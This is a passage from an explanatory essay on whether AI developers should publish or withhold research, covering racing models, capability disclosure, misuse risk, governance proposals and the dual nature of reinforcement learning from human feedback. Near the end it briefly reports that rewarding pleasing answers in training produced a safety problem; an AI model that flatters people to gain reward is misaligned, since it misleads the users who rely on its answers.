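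Openness makes the control problem harder because it narrows the gap between competitors. Suppose a developer has a finished system that needs six more months of safety work. With a year's lead, it can do that work and still be ahead. If several competitors have the same methods, waiting may let the least careful of them take the lead. A developer faces the same difficulty if a safety measure makes its model run a hundred times slower.

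Openness makes it less likely that one developer will keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself, but it also leaves more parties to bring into any worldwide agreement. If everybody has the methods, who leads depends largely on compute and data, so influence over AI would follow existing wealth and power more closely. But if only one idea is missing, a small group could add it to everyone else's published work and build advanced AI first.

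Bostrom expected openness to do mostly good in the near term and thought the danger would arise around the time very advanced AI arrived. A developer might therefore publish now and stop later. But if it can stop at any time, its openness today does not guarantee that it will share the benefits of advanced AI.

### A model in which publication slows developers

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, reaches a very different result. It models three developers during a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer uses 5% of its compute for safety and chooses how to divide the rest between serving customers and capability research, which makes models more powerful. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys the future value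 of all three, and a developer that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

The model depends on these quantities:

- V, the "value of a month", is how much the total hazard falls if all three developers take one month longer. For small amounts, a hazard of 0.01 is about a 1% chance of catastrophe.
- N is the number of developers, here three.
- r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%, which is what a developer loses by receiving its reward a month later.
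- κ is how much a head start matters. At 0.075, each month ahead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^0.075, or about 1.08.
- π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain, here one half.

Suppose one developer considers taking a month longer while the others carry on. The total hazard falls by only V/3, because two-thirds of it comes from the other developers. The delay costs the developer 0.25% through discounting and κ(N − 1)π/N, or 2.5%, through worse odds of winning the prize. It will delay only if V/3 is greater than 2.75%, which means:

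V > Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25% a month

If the prize were a lottery that ignored speed, the second cost would disappear and the threshold would be Nr, or 0.75%.

Now suppose that all three developers publish every capability finding immediately and work from a shared frontier. Nobody can get ahead, so the prize is again a lottery. Each developer's research moves all three forward, so if one cuts back, everyone finishes slightly later. The fall in hazard and the loss from discounting are then each a third of what they would be if all three cut back. The thirds cancel, leaving a threshold of r, or 0.25%. The threshold would be the same under a rule that set one research share for all three developers to maximise their joint value.

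In Gan's main scenario V falls as developers slow down, so a lower threshold leads to slower research.

| | Threshold for V, per month | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing with private findings | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Private findings, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Complete and immediate publication | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

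The 0.33% and 0.06% are shares of compute so small that developers would almost stop capability research. Gan assumed the 50% share, and took the 75% risk and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the 0.33% and 0.06% shares become 5.2% and 0.72%.

Gan names three ways in which real releases differ from this ideal. First, developers delay publication. By the model's formula, a six-month head start, the length of DeepMind's reported embargo, would multiply a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.6. Second, developers keep some research private, which again gives them a reason to speed up. Third, published findings reach foreign competitors, which the model does not include.

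Other assumptions matter just as much. In the model, developers all reach the end together once they share their findings, whereas a real company with more chips could train a better AI system from the same papers. The modelled developers also fear catastrophe enough to give up speed, which a company that thought the danger was slight would not do. The model leaves out revenue from customers and keeps each developer's research share fixed.

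Pooling ideas also brings no speed benefit in the model, where three developers that share everything progress no faster than one working alone with the same share of compute. Real developers that pooled ideas would avoid repeating each other's experiments, so they would advance faster if they kept spending the same amount. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) includes this effect. In its model, developers that cooperate progress faster and add to the risk of catastrophe, so they pay a fee to offset the added risk.

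Bostrom's conclusion seems more realistic under today's partial openness. A developer can read everyone else's papers while keeping its own latest improvement secret, so the race stays close and the developer still has a reason to win. Gan's result shows how complete the sharing would have to be to remove that reason.

### Secrecy about capabilities

A developer can reveal how capable its unreleased models are without revealing how it trained them. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can each speed up, slow down or pause while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. If each can see the other's progress, the threat that the other will resume racing can keep both slow. When capabilities stay hidden until release, a company can build a larger lead before its competitor responds, which makes speeding up more tempting.

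Earlier models differ on how knowing rivals' capabilities affects a race. In *Racing to the precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, finds that countries may compete less if they learn they are far apart in capability, but harder if they learn they are close. Disclosure therefore seems most useful when developers already want to slow down and need to check that others are doing so.

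### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* whether publishing a result does more to help people misuse it or to help others protect against that misuse. Attackers gain little if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway or cannot use it. They gain most in a "Goldilocks zone", where they are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to discover it.

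Publication also helps defenders only if it tells them something new that they can use. Their gain further depends on how many people will work on a defence, whether a good one exists, and how much it costs to put in place. Publishing is often the better choice for software flaws, because a company can write a fix within weeks and send it to users automatically. Flaws in mechanical locks can be harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys.

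Shevlane and Dafoe think many misuses of AI are more like the locks, because they exploit social habits that are useful and hard to give up. For example, criminals have faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and people cannot easily stop trusting familiar voices. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would reduce security in a significant fraction of AI cases. They also reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing, because everyone in a field could make that excuse. They argue that researchers should instead ask what decision they would want everyone in the field to make.

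The table applies their questions to GRPO, DeepSeek's general-purpose training method, and to a hypothetical method for training models to design viruses that spread more easily.

| Question | GRPO | Virus-design method |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Well-funded ones probably could, since the older PPO works nearly as well | Few could, since it takes expertise in both biology and AI |
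| Could they use it? | Only with a strong base model, chips and checkable problems | Perhaps cheaply, by training an open-weight model further |
| Would it help defenders? | Yes, for instance in training models to repair software | A little, if it showed which viruses to prepare for |
| Could they protect people in time? | It depends on the misuse | Probably not, since vaccines take time to develop and distribute |

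These answers are judgements, but they give a much stronger reason to withhold the virus method than to withhold GRPO. They do not settle whether GRPO should be withheld, because the framework concentrates on deliberate misuse and leaves out most of the benefits of science, as well as wider effects such as military instability. For a general training method, Bostrom's worry about a closer race may matter more than criminal misuse.

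### The case for restriction

*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, 2023) argues that open publication favours the least careful developers. Even if 90% of the groups trying to build human-level AI are cautious, the other 10% may be the most likely to build and release a powerful model. The researchers also thought scientists in authoritarian countries would struggle to discover the best methods, because much of the top talent was in the United States and Britain. DeepSeek's success with a largely home-grown team has weakened this argument.

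Wasil and colleagues share Bostrom's concern about the leader's safety margin. They imagine 20 major developers within three months of the leader, all under pressure to cut corners. But according to *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, the shared risk between bitter rivals can fall when the weaker one catches up, because a rival that is far behind may see recklessness as its only chance of winning. The safety margin is therefore a better argument for restriction among companies that compete for customers than among hostile states.

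Faster progress also leaves less time to prepare. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing would make technical safety research less likely to succeed, but it recommends international cooperation rather than secrecy. Bostrom notes that safety researchers already tend to share their work, so greater openness would speed up capability research more than safety research. He expects small increases in openness to have only a modest effect on speed. He adds that people who give priority to those alive today might welcome faster progress, since almost 1% of the population dies each year and very advanced AI might prevent many of those deaths.

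Wasil and colleagues also point out that a developer can publish a withheld result later but cannot take back a published one. In practice, though, secrecy can be hard to reverse too. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes the historian Alex Wellerstein on nuclear secrecy: "once the controls come in, they don't go away fast". Setting a review date for each withheld result would help, if someone had the authority to release it.

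### The case against restriction

Secrecy can slow safety research by keeping out the people most likely to notice a problem. Bostrom thought developers could fool themselves more easily about safety than about capability, because they get less objective feedback on safety. Outsiders have less to gain from the product and may correct that bias. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that secrecy makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. Supporters of restriction can reply that a developer could give selected outside researchers access without publishing. That might be enough for testing a model, but the public would still have to trust people the developer chose.

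An older objection to restriction is that it could concentrate power. Krakovna wrote in *Clopen AI* (2016) that many people were justifiably afraid of such concentration. Bostrom quotes Elon Musk, a founder of OpenAI, as saying that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI". The debate over open-weight models is similar. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites Brooks for the view that such models could check large technology companies and spread the economic benefits, and Harris for the view that open-source AI is "uniquely dangerous".

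Wasil and colleagues reply that distributing power is generally good but can be counterproductive when a technology is dangerous and developers are racing. They admit that their argument depends on the leading companies being fairly responsible. Publication may also spread power less than its supporters hope. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* models developers who all share the same methods. Those with small budgets catch up on measures with a ceiling, such as the success rate on a fixed set of tasks, but the richest can keep their lead on measures without one, such as how long a task an AI agent can complete. Publishing methods would therefore spread some capabilities widely but leave others with the developers who have the most chips.

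Restriction could also harm universities and poorer countries, which can rarely afford to rediscover what large companies know. Bostrom suggested that free software might reduce inequality, though only among people with the hardware and skill to use it. Losing access to frontier methods may do little direct harm, since Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable ones help little at small scale. Teaching and independent criticism would suffer more, because a university can explain a published method or find its flaws without training a frontier model. A ban limited to narrow topics would avoid most of this harm, unlike a general ban on better training methods.

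Attempts to keep methods in one country can make foreign-born researchers suspect. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* warns of racist or xenophobic bias, citing the case of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born aerospace engineer. The United States deported Qian over unproven allegations of spying, and he later built missile systems for China. The essay still favours efforts to prevent espionage, partly because spies narrow the leader's safety margin. A company can reduce the unfairness by applying the same access rules to everyone, but not if it needs government clearances that exclude most foreigners.

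The same essay describes how spying damages relations between states. The discovery in 1946 that the physicist Alan Nunn May had spied for the Soviet Union may have reduced the chance of international control of nuclear weapons. This supports arguments both for and against restriction. Better secrecy might prevent such betrayals, but each country may also suspect the worst about work it cannot see.

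Secrecy can also rule out a useful bargain, because a leader that shares nothing cannot offer discoveries in exchange for limits on a rival's technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models an agreement in which a country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for leading are high, the agreement can prevent a race only if the gap between the two countries is neither too small nor too large.

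### Partial restrictions

Delay is the mildest restriction. Wasil and colleagues propose that researchers write up a sensitive finding, time-stamp it securely and keep it in a private archive. They would publish it once another team published something similar, or after a set time if they chose. Robert Hooke did much the same in the 17th century when he announced his law of springs as an anagram, which protected his claim without revealing the law. The plan gives researchers some credit for their work, but someone has to decide when two findings are similar enough.

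Voluntary review is more flexible. Wasil and colleagues suggest a review board with members from a company's safety, governance and security teams. Researchers would first answer a questionnaire about the risks of their work, and in 2023 Wasil and colleagues expected the board to examine three to ten major decisions a year in full. They acknowledge that staff might treat the questionnaire as a formality, and that a reviewer might fear retaliation for opposing a paper the company's leaders wanted to publish. A board's decision to withhold research can also be hard to distinguish from ordinary commercial secrecy. Anthropic said in 2023 that it rarely published capability research because it did not want to speed up AI progress, but withholding that research also protected it from competitors.

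Governments or journals could instead restrict narrow classes of results, such as the virus-design method. This option follows most directly from Shevlane and Dafoe's framework and would leave most research unrestricted. It would do little to slow general progress because, as Bostrom observed, most basic AI research is useful for many purposes. The H5N1 case also shows how hard it is to give sensitive details only to those who need them.

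Sharing safety methods while keeping capability methods private has the widest support. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends collaboration on safety research to avoid a race to the bottom. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. In Gan's model, developers would lose part of the safety benefit by going faster. If safety research became 25% more productive and developers kept the same speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But racing developers would raise their research share from 50% to 61%, so the risk would fall only to 66%.

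### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques was clearly good, as long as it did not reveal too much else. Reinforcement learning from human feedback shows how hard that condition can be to meet. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind asked people to compare short clips of a simulated robot and used their choices to teach it to do a backflip. The aim was partly safety, because people can often recognise what they want a machine to do even when they cannot write it down exactly.

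Training with human feedback also made language models far more useful. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Models trained with human feedback also made up facts less often. The same training improved both control and usefulness, so nobody could have published a method for one without revealing the method for the other.

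A rule that let researchers publish only safety methods would have been hard to apply. If officials had judged the technique by its purpose, they would have released it and given competitors a major commercial advance. Judging it by its effect on models' usefulness would have kept it from outside safety researchers, who have since studied its failures. Reports of failures can also help competitors. For example, DeepSeek's warning about the safety problem of rewarding pleasing answers for too long helped other developers avoid a wasted training run.

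Test results for dangerous behaviour, reports of accidents and tools for monitoring a finished model reveal relatively little about how to train a better one, so developers could share them freely. Safety methods that change what a model learns to do, including much of the work on making models follow instructions, are harder to separate from work that makes models more capable. Developers would have to consider each of these methods individually and accept that some will also help their competitors.
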